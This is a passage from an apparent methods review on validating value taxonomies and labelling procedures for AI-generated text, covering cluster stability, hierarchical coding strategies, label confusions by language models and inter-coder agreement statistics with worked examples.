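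Zhang and colleagues compared the lowest categories with the *adjusted Rand index*, which ignores the levels above. It takes every pair of items, checks whether two groupings agree on putting the pair together, and corrects for chance, so that 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. Suppose that one run sorts 20 values into two groups of ten, and another run differs only in moving one value across. Of the 190 possible pairs, 90 are together in the first run, 91 in the other, and 81 in both. Random groups of the same sizes would share about 90 × 91 / 190, or 43.1, pairs. The index is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, where 90.5 is the average of 90 and 91:

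(81 − 43.1) / (90.5 − 43.1) ≈ 0.80.

One moved value in 20 is therefore enough to lower the index to 0.80.

The *path score* used for the hierarchy compares the chains of category names that lead from the top of each tree down to a given paper. It approaches 1 when the names are similar in meaning and come in the same order, and it falls for every level that only one tree has.

| Comparison on the ten surveys | Lowest categories (adjusted Rand) | Hierarchy (path score) |
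|---|---|---|
| Annotator with annotator | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Annotator with expert | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Model with expert | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Model with model | 0.46 | 0.48 |

On the lowest categories, models matched the expert better than the two annotators matched each other. One annotator scored 0.70 against the expert and the other 0.23. People can divide the same papers in different but equally defensible ways, and a single expert's grouping is only one of them, so a modest difference in agreement with it is weak evidence that models organise papers better than people.

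The models did far worse than the annotators on the hierarchy. They scored 0.28, barely above the 0.27 that Zhang and colleagues got by putting every paper into one category. The models scored low partly because they built trees with three or four levels, while the experts' trees averaged 4.9. When Zhang and colleagues cut the expert's tree to the depth of the tree being scored, the models' score rose to 0.39 and the annotators' score stayed at 0.54.

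The path score is also flawed because it depends mostly on the names and shape of a tree, and much less on whether the papers are in the right categories. When Zhang and colleagues kept the expert's tree but shuffled the papers among its categories at random, the shuffled version still scored 0.49, nearly as high as the agreement between the annotators. The models' poor result therefore mainly shows that they built flatter trees and chose different names.

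When told how many levels to build, GPT-5 matched the experts' depth, but two thirds of its lowest categories then held a single paper, and its adjusted Rand index fell from 0.29 to 0.15. People who build value taxonomies usually set the number of levels in advance, so they should count the categories with only one member. They should also repeat the placement check at each level, asking people to choose among the categories one level up, and score a scrambled version of the tree for comparison.

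### Rerunning the procedure

If a rerun produces different groups, the original groups partly reflect chance or the program's settings. The researcher should change one thing at a time: the random seed, the embedding model, the language model or the number of groups.

Changing only the random seed can change the clusters. *One note in three* (2026) sorts 618 findings about AI scribes (systems that write up notes) into clusters. Three seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.73 between runs. Trying 24 combinations of other settings gave 17 to 54 clusters and left 33 to 119 findings unclustered. The researchers had written down a target of 6 to 16 clusters beforehand. No combination met it, so they kept the one that came closest. Fixing the target in advance is good practice because researchers may be tempted to try many trees and keep the one that reads best.

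Results can vary more when a language model does the sorting. In *AgentGrad* (2026), five runs on the same items agreed at only 0.52 on one dataset and 0.41 on another. *RAILS* (2026) reports that swapping the language model had by far a larger effect than swapping the embedding model. In its method, embeddings only select candidate labels, and the language model makes the decision. The algorithm behind *Values in the Wild* divides the work in a similar way, so rerunning it with a different language model would probably reveal more than changing the embeddings.

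Items that fit no category are another source of instability. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) includes a test on a collection of user requests, 1,000 of which fit none of the collection's known topics. One run put 711 of them into ordinary topics, while another put only 109 there. Agreement with the known topics averaged 0.60 and varied widely between runs, but it was 0.89 and hardly varied for the requests that did have a topic. Removing labels that aren't values before clustering may likewise make a value taxonomy more stable.

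Clustering is usually less stable when there are more groups. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) reports that agreement between five k-means runs on the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, fell as the number of clusters rose. The macro tier is therefore likely to change less between reruns than the tiers below it, and researchers should test each tier they plan to report.

Even a stable grouping may have no natural boundaries. In *JE-IRT* (2025), ten random seeds gave nearly the same results at every number of clusters from 37 to 87, but the clusters were poorly separated. K-means can divide a continuous cloud of points in the same place every time. Different models may also reproduce a grouping because they have similar tendencies. In *TaxoBench*, agreement on the lowest categories was twice as high between models as between the two people.

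For a value study, the stability of the headline result matters more than the adjusted Rand index. If a study reports that 31% of a model's values are practical, the researcher should recompute that share for every rerun and publish the range.

### Counting gaps and unused labels

Coverage is the share of values, or of passages, that fit a specific category rather than "other". Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*, which extended an existing taxonomy of privacy concerns using 601,257 app reviews. They treated a concern as unassigned if its cosine similarity to every existing category was below 0.5. The method is quick, but embeddings place opposites close together, so *recklessness* could count as covered in a value taxonomy because it contains *caution*.

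A large "other" category can be correct. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) decided not to report coverage in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, a study of software engineering taxonomies, because their material included noise that belonged in "other". Some chatbot conversations belong there too, since a request to convert miles to kilometres may express no value. To measure how many values the taxonomy misses, someone has to read a sample of the "other" cases and count only those that express one.

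The opposite problem is a label that no coder chooses. Nakashima and colleagues counted the share of labels that coders used at least once, which is a sensible measure if the sample is large enough. Most labels in *Values in the Wild* appear in fewer than 0.04% of conversations, so a pilot of 500 conversations would have at least an 82% chance (0.9996⁵⁰⁰) of missing any given one of them. Because an unused micro label may just be rare, the count is more informative for the middle and broad categories.

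Both counts can look excellent even when the taxonomy is bad. A category called *doing the right thing* would cover nearly everything, and coders would use it constantly, but they would disagree about what falls outside it. Researchers therefore need to report coverage together with how well coders agree.

### New coders and new texts

Nakashima and colleagues compared how consistently coders could apply taxonomies made by people and by models. They took eight taxonomies that researchers had built by hand from material such as bug reports and source code, then used two automated methods, each with five language models, to build taxonomies from the same material. In the first method, TnT-LLM, a language model drafts categories and revises them batch by batch. The second, CLIMB, clusters embeddings and has a language model name the clusters.

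Three language models then each independently assigned every item to one of the categories in the lowest tier. Nakashima and colleagues measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

| Who or what made the taxonomy | Agreement at the lowest level | Labels used at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.59 | 95% |
| TnT-LLM | 0.57 to 0.65 | 86% to 93% |
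| CLIMB | 0.49 to 0.59 | 95% to 98% |

The ranges cover the five models that built the taxonomies. TnT-LLM's taxonomies were about as easy to apply consistently as the researchers' own, and CLIMB's were usually harder. CLIMB's labels were used most, which confirms that use alone is a poor sign of quality.

One of their examples shows how overlapping categories reduce agreement. A software build fails because it can't connect to a server in time. All three coders chose the timeout category in the researchers' taxonomy and the network connectivity and timeout category in TnT-LLM's. With CLIMB's taxonomy, they split between "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness". Overlapping entries in Russo and colleagues' list, such as *care* and *compassion*, could divide coders in the same way. Across all the taxonomies, agreement was higher where categories overlapped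 less (a correlation of 0.31), but it was unrelated to how much of the subject they covered.

Agreement also tended to be lower at the more specific levels. For a four-level taxonomy of problems in quantum software, it fell from 0.53 at the top level to 0.43 at the bottom with the researchers' version, and from 0.47 to 0.37 with TnT-LLM's. A researcher who calculates agreement for each tier can report results at the most specific tier that coders apply reliably, and treat anything below it as illustrative.

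The coders in this study were models, so the results don't show how well people would do. The models also coded the same items the taxonomies came from, and a taxonomy is likely to fit those items better than new ones. A value study can avoid this problem by setting aside a fifth of its texts before extracting any labels, and adding some texts from a different setting. If a tree built from career advice works on the career advice that was set aside but leaves 30% of the values in medical advice under "other", the tree is specific to career advice.

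### What the groups are for

A tree can pass all these checks and still be wrong for a given purpose. Most value taxonomies group labels by meaning, which works for describing what texts express. But a developer may want to know what else will change if a model is trained to be more empathetic, and values with similar meanings may not change together.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, built a taxonomy called VALUEMAP for the developer's question. They represent each value as a direction in a model's internal space, as Han and colleagues did for Schwartz's values, but they calculate the direction from answers the model wrote for and against the value. Two values count as similar if their directions are close.

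To test whether these similarities predict anything, Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. They trained copies of four open models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, using two training methods. They put each copy in situations where two values conflict and measured how its support for all 66 had shifted. They scored each shift as a fraction of the largest possible change in that direction. For example, if a model favours honesty in 60% of conflicts before it is trained on kindness, a rise to 80% scores 0.5 and a fall to 30% scores −0.5.

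Similarity between the directions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with these scores, compared with 0.05 for similarity between embeddings of the values' written descriptions, the usual basis for grouping by meaning. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because a similarity measure gives each pair of values a single number, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects kindness. A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

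Embedding the example answers instead of the descriptions worked much better with the same embedding model. So part of the problem with grouping by meaning may be that a short description includes too little about how a value works in practice. Researchers who cluster value labels could try embedding the passages behind each label as well as its name.

Liu and colleagues also trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then gave each model a conversation with an inserted answer that violated its values and asked it to continue. Models trained on sets with more similar directions kept to their values more often (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between descriptions did not reliably predict this.

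For VALUEMAP itself, they took the 266 first-level clusters from *Values in the Wild*, calculated a direction for each with the model Olmo-3.1-32B, and clustered the directions into four groups:

- **Attunement**: healthy relationships and users' emotional growth.
- **Rigour**: careful reasoning, objectivity and doing tasks well.
- **Stewardship**: the long-term good of society and of third parties.
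- **Integrity**: professional norms, honesty and truth-seeking.

Liu and colleagues chose to have four groups, just as Huang and colleagues chose five for *Values in the Wild*, so the taxonomies should be judged by which values they group together. Liu and colleagues sorted the 49 trained values into each taxonomy's groups and checked whether values in the same group had similar training effects. They scored each taxonomy by how many standard deviations it was above random groups of the same sizes. VALUEMAP scored 2.61. LitmusValues, which has 16 categories based on theories of human values, scored 1.62, and *Values in the Wild* scored 0.95. If the random scores follow a normal distribution, about one random grouping in six would do as well as *Values in the Wild*, and about one in 200 as well as VALUEMAP.

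This is good evidence that VALUEMAP predicts the side effects of training better than *Values in the Wild* does, particularly because it also scored higher on models that were not used to build it. But *Values in the Wild* was not designed to predict training effects, so a low score on this test is not evidence that it describes conversations badly. The results also don't show that a coder could reliably tell *integrity* from *rigour* in a piece of advice; testing that would require the placement and application checks.

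VALUEMAP's groups are also less stable than the similarities they are based on. When Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with another model, Qwen-3-8B, the similarities between values correlated at 0.82 with the originals, but the adjusted Rand index between the two sets of groups was only 0.24. Many values probably lie near the boundary between groups, so a small change in similarity can move them from one group to another. The index between VALUEMAP and *Values in the Wild* was 0.10, so the two group values in largely different ways.

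If coders record specific labels, researchers can group those labels after coding, both by meaning and by training effects. Each label can have one parent category in each grouping, so researchers can use the same coded texts to study both.

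## Assigning labels in a tiered scheme

Even with a tested taxonomy, a coder has to decide which tier to start at. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his mother into a care home, and the chatbot answers, "Visit two homes together first, and check that there is a nurse on duty at night."

In **rolling up**, a coder chooses the most specific label that fits, such as *elderly welfare*, and takes the broader categories from the tree, here *care for vulnerable people* and then *protective values*. In **group-first** coding, the coder first chooses a broad group, such as *protective values*, and then sees only the values inside it. A coder can also label **each tier separately**, so that no choice limits another, and reconcile the labels afterwards.

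A perfect coder would get the same labels from all three procedures, but the procedures differ in how a mistake affects the result. If a coder rolls up and picks *patient safety* instead of *elderly welfare*, the broad group is probably still right. If a group-first coder decides that the answer is mainly about family and picks *social values*, they can no longer choose *elderly welfare*. If the tiers are coded separately, the same mistake leaves a visible conflict between *social values* and *elderly welfare*, which somebody can check.

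### One label, several or none

Whichever tier comes first, the codebook has to set how many labels a text may get. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, counted the labels in Touché's collection of news articles and manifestos. About half of the sentences have no value label, and the rest have 1.13 on average. If coders had to give every sentence exactly one value, they would invent one for about half of the sentences and drop at least one for another 6%. Longer texts would lose more labels. Claude's conversations in *Values in the Wild* had four AI values on average, so a single label would leave out three of them.

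A tiered scheme needs a "none" option at each tier. If a coder is sure that an answer expresses a protective value but none of the more specific labels fits, they should be able to stop at *protective values* instead of picking the closest one.

Written definitions usually help language models, as they help people and trained classifiers. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested several prompts on four small language models. A prompt with a one-line definition of each value raised macro-F1 compared with a plain request, from 0.11 to 0.18 for Ministral 8B and from 0.18 to 0.22 for Gemma 2 9B. It lowered the score of the weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0.09 to 0.07.

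Good definitions also specify when a value does not apply. Rakshit and colleagues rewrote their definitions after comparing a model's labels with people's. Under the new rules, the model may choose benevolence only if the advice clearly prioritizes a specific person close to the user, and universalism only if the concern extends beyond a particular in-group.

### How errors compound

Errors compound in group-first labelling, as they do for the panel of models in *VALUEFLOW*. If the first stage keeps 90% of the true cases and the second finds 80% of those, the two stages together find 72% (0.9 × 0.8). Adding an initial stage that filters out text expressing no value, and that also keeps 90% of the true cases, would lower this to about 65%.

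The group stage also removes false alarms, though, and this can be worth the loss. Suppose that 100 texts express *elderly welfare*, and that a coder who goes straight to the specific labels finds 80 of them but also applies the label to 80 other texts. F1 is twice the number of correct labels, divided by the number of labels given plus the number of true cases:

2 × 80 / (160 + 100) = 0.62.

A group-first coder who finds 72 of the true cases instead of 80 reaches the same F1 if the false alarms fall from 80 to 62. Only a group stage that is right most of the time could remove those 18 false alarms while losing just eight true cases.

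Rolling value labels up into groups can compound errors. A text usually counts towards a group if it has any of the group's values, so one false value label is enough to put a text in the wrong group. If a coder wrongly marks each value in 2% of the texts that don't express it, and these mistakes are independent, a group of four values gets a false label in 1 − 0.98⁴, or 8%, of the texts that express none of them. For a group of seven values, the rate is 13%. The larger group would therefore look more common even if the texts expressed both equally often.

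### Schwartz's groups in 74,000 sentences

In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (February 2026), Yeste and Rosso tested whether choosing a group of values first helps a classifier find the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory. They used the English version of Touché's collection, which has 74,231 sentences, most of them machine translations.

They trained versions of DeBERTa, a language model that researchers use to classify text, and compared three systems. The direct system predicts each value without using the groups. The group-first system also predicts the groups, and sets a value's probability to zero if it predicts that the value's group is absent. The longest pipeline first predicts whether the sentence expresses any value, then the groups, then the values.

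They used eight overlapping groups in four opposing pairs. Four are Schwartz's usual groups. The other four are personal focus and social focus, and growth (which includes self-direction and benevolence) and self-protection (which includes security and power). The table compares the best average F1 for each pair with the score a program would get by assigning both groups to every sentence. If a share *p* of sentences belongs to a group, this program has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1 for that group, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

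| Pair of groups | Best classifier | Both groups for every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and self-protection | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Social and personal focus | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Openness to change and conservation | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Growth and self-protection are the most common pair, so assigning them to every sentence scores fairly well, which helps make them look easiest to classify. The classifiers improved most over this kind of baseline on self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Openness scores low (0.34, compared with 0.50 for conservation) at least partly because only 8% of the sentences express it.

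Groups that a classifier detects this unreliably make a poor first stage. On the growth values, the best group-first system had a macro-F1 of 0.271, compared with 0.286 for the direct system. The scores were 0.306 and 0.321 on the self-protection values, and 0.287 and 0.305 on the personal-focus values. All three differences were statistically significant, and the group stage brought no reliable gain elsewhere. Yeste and Rosso attribute this mainly to compounding errors, since a system that misses a group can't assign any of the values in it.

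Researchers should score a pipeline on every text that enters it, because they can easily overlook this loss if they score only the texts that pass the first stage. When Yeste and Rosso tested the group classifier on the full test set, it scored 0.58 for growth and self-protection, with or without the "any value?" stage. When they tested it only on the sentences that stage let through, it scored 0.77. The second test was easier because a larger share of its sentences expressed each group and the wrongly removed sentences no longer counted.

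In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso report an F1 of about 0.73 for the "any value?" stage, not far above the 0.67 that a program would score by always answering yes. With this stage, macro-F1 for the 19 values averaged 0.302 over three training runs, compared with an average of 0.316 for a system that assigned the values directly, using the same input features.

### Thresholds and ensembles

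A classifier gives each value a probability, and researchers choose the threshold at which it becomes a label. The usual threshold of 0.5 works badly for rare values. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 sentences a 40% chance of expressing humility, and 40 of them do. It labels none of the sentences at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes it label all 100, 40 correctly and 60 incorrectly, which raises F1 for these sentences from 0 to 0.57.

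But counting those labels would make humility look two and a half times as common as it is. The threshold with the best F1 can distort a value profile unless the researcher corrects the frequencies afterwards.

In the study of Schwartz's groups, tuning a separate threshold for each label raised macro-F1 by up to 0.05. But for openness and conservation, tuning lowered the basic classifier's score from 0.42 to 0.38, probably because openness is so rare that its threshold fitted chance patterns in the validation data. For social and personal focus, tuning alone raised the basic classifier's score from 0.41 to 0.43. Yeste and Rosso also describe tuning as raising that score from 0.41 to 0.57, but the classifiers that reached 0.57 had extra input features, such as word lists.

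Small ensembles, which average the probabilities of several classifiers, raised the score by up to a further 0.02. Yeste and Rosso trained each classifier only once and advise caution about differences below 0.01 to 0.02, so this gain is borderline. The evidence for tuning the threshold is stronger. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso used one tuned threshold for all 19 values, which raised macro-F1 from 0.282 to 0.315 and helped in each of three training runs. Tuning also took almost no extra computation, whereas an ensemble of three classifiers triples the computation needed for training and labelling.

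All these scores are low, regardless of procedure. Macro-F1 gives every value equal weight, including humility, which occurs in only about 30 of the 14,569 test sentences, so a few rare values pull the average down. But common values are hard too. The best system in Touché's competition scored 0.49 on societal security, the most common value.

### When the tree helps

Group-first labelling can do much better when the list of specific labels is long. In *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, Yoshimura and Kashima (2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini on two collections unrelated to values. One contains research abstracts sorted into seven fields and 136 topics, and the other contains Amazon reviews sorted into six departments, 62 categories and 309 product types. Every text has exactly one correct label at each level.

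They compared rolling up and group-first labelling with a third prompt, in which the model chose from a list of complete paths, such as "Medical Sciences > Alzheimer's Disease". The table shows how often the model was right when the prompt included no worked examples.

| Procedure | Topic (136) | Field (7) | Product type (309) | Department (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling up | 39.3% | 67.7% | 25.7% | 63.7% |
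| Group-first | 40.5% | 61.6% | 43.6% | 84.7% |
| Complete paths | 40.1% | 62.7% | 49.1% | 81.7% |

For the abstracts, the procedures did about equally well on topics. Rolling up identified the field best, even though the model was never given the field names. For the reviews, rolling up did far worse at both levels. One likely reason is that a product type's name can be hard to interpret without its department, while a research topic's name usually makes sense by itself.

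The group-first procedure's errors also compounded on the reviews. It got 84.7% of departments right, then 68.0% of categories where the department was right, then 75.4% of product types where the category was right. Multiplying the three gives 43.4%, almost exactly the accuracy in the table. Complete paths avoid these irreversible choices and still show each label in context, but they need prompts of about 3,350 tokens per review, compared with 1,340 for rolling up and 510 for group-first labelling. Complete paths would be expensive with thousands of value labels, as in *Values in the Wild*.

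### Which values models confuse

How well rolling up works depends on which labels a coder confuses. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. For each text, the models ranked the three values that fitted best. The main analysis excluded one model because it often failed to give a usable answer. The other 20 put the correct value first 68.3% of the time and had it among their three choices 89.2% of the time.

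In about half of the errors (50.9%), the model chose a neighbour of the correct value on Schwartz's circle. The researchers estimated the share expected by chance at 24.4% by shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors. When a model chose a neighbouring value, the correct one was its second or third choice 87.5% of the time.

Some of the confusions run mostly one way:

| Pair of values | First read as second | Second read as first |
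|---|---|---|
| Universalism, benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity, security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition, conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation, hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The boundary between stimulation and hedonism is unclear, and the errors go both ways, so they nearly cancel out in label counts. The errors in the other three pairs don't cancel out. Models found only 47.5% of the universalism texts, so their label counts would make universalism look much rarer than it was.

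Chetvergov and colleagues read 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same mistake. In the universalism texts, the models had reduced concern for everyone to care between individuals. The models also tended to mistake security for power, interpreting protective measures as attempts to dominate.

The prompt probably contributed to this, because it named the values without defining them. A model given only the word "benevolence" may well include kindness to strangers, which Schwartz's definition excludes. A rule like the one Rakshit and colleagues wrote might prevent many of these errors, but Chetvergov and colleagues tested only one prompt.

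The models also differed a lot. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases, while Gemma-4-26B labeled 85.9% of all texts correctly and made most of the common mistakes much less often. Anyone planning to use a model as a coder therefore has to test that particular model.

#### How hard the texts were

The 68.3% is probably too optimistic for ordinary texts. To find the correct labels, Chetvergov and colleagues had two models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, label 43,165 texts, and kept only those on which both chose the same value. That left 14,516, or about a third, from which they took the highest-scoring texts for each value. This probably removed most of the hard cases. It also removed texts without a clear value, since GPT-4.1-mini could answer "none" and did so for 12% to 31% of the texts, depending on the value ValueLlama had chosen. The 20 models in the main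 analysis did not have that option.

Twelve people then labelled the 1,000 texts, two for each text, using a guide that defined every value. At least one of the two chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. The two people agreed on the main value for only 62.4% of the texts (a kappa of 0.58), even though the texts had been selected for clarity. Some of the disagreement probably arose because a text expressed two values and each person could choose only one.

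Individual human judgements matched the "correct" labels 78.1% of the time, less often than Gemma-4-26B did. Models produced those labels, so this doesn't show that Gemma recognises values better than people do. The labels' origin doesn't fully explain the confusions, however, because all the main ones also appear in the 611 texts where both people confirmed the label. The models' accuracy on those texts was only slightly higher, at 70.6%.

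### How label errors affect group profiles

Two of these confusions have very different effects after rolling up. For example, a model might label 100 texts, ten for each of Schwartz's ten values. One universalism text reads "Every child in the country deserves the same schooling", and one security text reads "The station needs guards after last week's attack". Suppose the model labels three of the ten universalism texts as benevolence, close to the rate in the study, and three of the ten security texts as power, but labels the rest correctly.

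| Value or group | True number | Model's count |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 10 | 7 |
| Benevolence | 10 | 13 |
| **Self-transcendence** (both of these) | 20 | 20 |
| Security | 10 | 7 |
| Power | 10 | 13 |
| **Conservation** (security, conformity, tradition) | 30 | 27 |
| **Self-enhancement** (power, achievement) | 20 | 23 |

Universalism and benevolence belong to the same group, so rolling labels up to the group level removes the confusion between them. Rolling up cannot correct confusion between security and power, which are neighbours on the circle but belong to different groups. Three texts containing requests for protection were labelled as power and therefore still count as self-enhancement.

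The distortion grows with the number of texts that express the misread value. If 50 of the 100 texts were about security, the same error rate would move 15 texts from conservation to self-enhancement. A model that looks accurate on a balanced test could therefore badly distort a profile of speeches about policing.

In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, 55.5% of the errors gave a text a label from the wrong group. Combining the labels into groups still raised accuracy from 68.3% to 82.0%, but the resulting profile was skewed. Openness to change rose from about 30% of the labels to 35%, while conservation fell by 3.0 percentage points and self-transcendence by 1.8. The share of self-enhancement was almost exactly right, even though models repeatedly mislabelled security as power, because about as many texts were wrongly left out of the group as were wrongly included. A correct group share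 is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels in that group are correct.

Chetvergov and colleagues placed hedonism, one of the values with two possible parent groups, under openness to change. Stimulation is in the same group, so confusing the two values had no effect on their group profile. If they had placed hedonism under self-enhancement, the same errors would have moved texts between groups in both directions.

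### Reconciling separate tiers

When a coder labels each tier separately, some texts get a value that doesn't belong to the chosen group, or a group but no value inside it. Yeste and Rosso's group-first system uses separate classifiers for groups and values, and resolves every conflict in favour of the group. Its poor results are evidence against that rule, but Yeste and Rosso didn't test softer ones.

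A softer rule lets strong evidence for a value outweigh the structure of the theory. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso) applies this idea to the circle instead of the groups. It scores each label by how far its probability is above its threshold, in log-odds. Choosing two near neighbours adds a small bonus to the total, choosing two opposing values subtracts 0.2, and each label after the first subtracts 0.02. The program picks the set of labels with the highest total.

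For example, suppose that tradition scores 0.5 and stimulation, its opposite on the circle, scores 0.1. Tradition alone gives 0.5, while both together give 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.38, so the program drops stimulation. If stimulation scored 0.3, the pair would give 0.58 and the program would keep both.

With this method, the labels fitted Schwartz's circle better, and a randomly reordered circle did not produce the same improvement. But Yeste and Rosso chose settings to keep macro-F1 about the same, so the better fit did not make the labels more accurate. The method could make labels worse on chatbot advice, which often supports opposing values at once.

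In a small study, it is safer to have a person read the texts on which the tiers conflict. This also shows which values are hard to tell apart. If most conflicts are between security and self-enhancement, the codebook needs a clearer rule for distinguishing protection from control.

### Choosing a procedure

Rolling up is the best default for value coding because it keeps the specific labels, which researchers can regroup later. It works best when the label names make sense without their categories and the full list fits into one prompt. Before publishing a group profile, researchers should check a sample for confusions between labels in different groups, since rolling up does not remove these errors.

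Group-first labelling makes sense when the list is too long for one prompt, or when many labels are ambiguous without the category above them. The first stage should then keep every plausible group, and the second stage can remove false positives. Suppose keeping two groups instead of one raises the share of true cases that pass the first stage from 90% to 98%. If the second stage still finds 80% of those, the share of true cases found overall rises from 72% to 78%.

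Labelling each tier separately takes more work, but it is worthwhile when a study's main claim is about the groups. A researcher who wants to report that one party appeals to conservation more than another could have coders assign the groups directly on a sample and compare the result with the rolled-up labels. If the two methods disagree about which party appeals to conservation more, the researcher should not report a ranking until someone has read the texts that the methods labelled differently.

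## Measuring agreement among human coders

Two people who code the same texts will label some of them differently, whichever tier they start from. The more often they disagree, the less anyone can conclude from the labels. If trained readers can't agree on which speeches appeal to security, a ranking of parties by how often they appeal to it may depend mostly on who did the coding.

To measure agreement, researchers have coders work without seeing each other's labels, then compare the labels using one of several formulas. The formulas can give very different results for the same labels.

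### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

**Raw agreement** is the share of texts to which both coders gave the same label. It makes coders look better than they are when a value is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 texts and mark whether each expresses humility:

| | B marks humility | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks humility** | 2 | 4 |
| **A doesn't** | 4 | 90 |

The two coders agree on 92 of 100 texts, but in 90 of those neither saw any humility. They agree on two of the ten texts where at least one of them saw it.

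**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, p_e, is what the coders would reach if each used the label as often as they did but scattered it over the texts at random. Each marked six texts in 100, so

p_e = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887

κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

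A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the value had been common, with 46 texts marked by both coders and 46 by neither, p_e would be 0.5, and the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

With so few positive cases, kappa is also very uncertain. If coder B had marked one more of the texts that A marked, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with a standard formula, is about −0.07 to 0.65. Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) does. In this method, researchers draw texts at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, recalculate the coefficient, and do this a few hundred times to see how much it varies. Coding more texts that are likely to express the value narrows the interval. But kappa depends on how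 common the value is, so a result from that enriched sample doesn't carry over to ordinary texts.

Some researchers think kappa is too low for rare labels. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes Gwet's AC1 as a more stable alternative because it calculates expected agreement differently. For the humility table, AC1 is 0.91, which seems far too high for two coders who agreed on only two of the ten texts that at least one of them had labeled with humility. It is safer to report kappa with the table's four cells, so that readers can see where the agreement came from.

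### More coders, missing labels and scales

**Fleiss' kappa** extends the idea to three or more coders. For each text, it uses the share of pairs of coders who agree. If *n* coders label a text and n_j of them choose label *j*, that share is

Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If five of eight coders choose security and three choose power, the share of coder pairs that agree is (5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (8 × 7), or 0.46. The average of this share over all texts is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is the sum of each label's squared share of the whole set. The rest of the formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

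**Krippendorff's alpha** works with disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels given to the same text, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. With two coders and no missing labels, alpha is usually very close to Cohen's kappa, and both are 0.29 in the humility example. Alpha has the advantage of handling missing labels and letting the researcher decide how much each kind of disagreement counts.

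| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Always, alongside another measure |
| Cohen's kappa | Two coders each put every text in one category |
| Weighted kappa | Two coders score every text on an ordered scale, so near misses deserve some credit |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more coders, with the same number for every text |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels are missing, coders did unequal amounts of work, or some disagreements are worse than others |

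Ratings on a scale can have a problem similar to that of rare values. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators rated the coherence of justifications written by language models from 0 to 10. Their average scores were within one point of each other in 92% of cases, yet alpha was −0.04 because the scores varied so little from item to item that random pairs of scores were just as close. The low alpha correctly indicates that the ratings can't be used to distinguish good justifications from slightly worse ones, but it doesn't mean that the annotators disagreed badly.

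### Agreement at different tiers

In a tiered scheme, measured agreement depends on both the tier and the formula. Suppose two coders give each of 100 texts one of four values. Security and conformity belong to the conservation group, while power and achievement belong to the self-enhancement group. Each coder uses each value 25 times. They choose the same value for 60 texts, different values from the same group for 32, and values from different groups for eight, so they agree on 60% of the texts by value and 92% by group.

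Two random choices match on the value a quarter of the time and on the group half of the time. At the micro tier, kappa is therefore

(0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47,

and at the macro tier it is

(0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84.

A researcher can also give partial credit when coders choose the same group but different values. With half credit, the observed agreement is 0.60 + 0.32/2, or 0.76, and the chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/2, or 0.375. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.62. Half credit is an arbitrary choice, so researchers should set the amount of credit before they see the results.

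Now suppose that the coders still agree on 60 texts, but all 40 disagreements are between groups, spread evenly. Raw agreement at the macro tier is still 60%, and kappa is

(0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20,

well below the 0.47 at the micro tier. Rolling up can't lower raw agreement when each text has one label, because two coders who chose the same value also chose the same group. It can lower kappa because chance agreement is higher with fewer categories.

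In this example, kappa rises after rolling up only if more than a third of the disagreements are within a group. A third would be within a group by chance, since one of the three wrong values is in the same group as the right one. So a rise in kappa is evidence that coders confuse values in the same group more often than they would by chance, while a rise in raw agreement alone could be due to chance.

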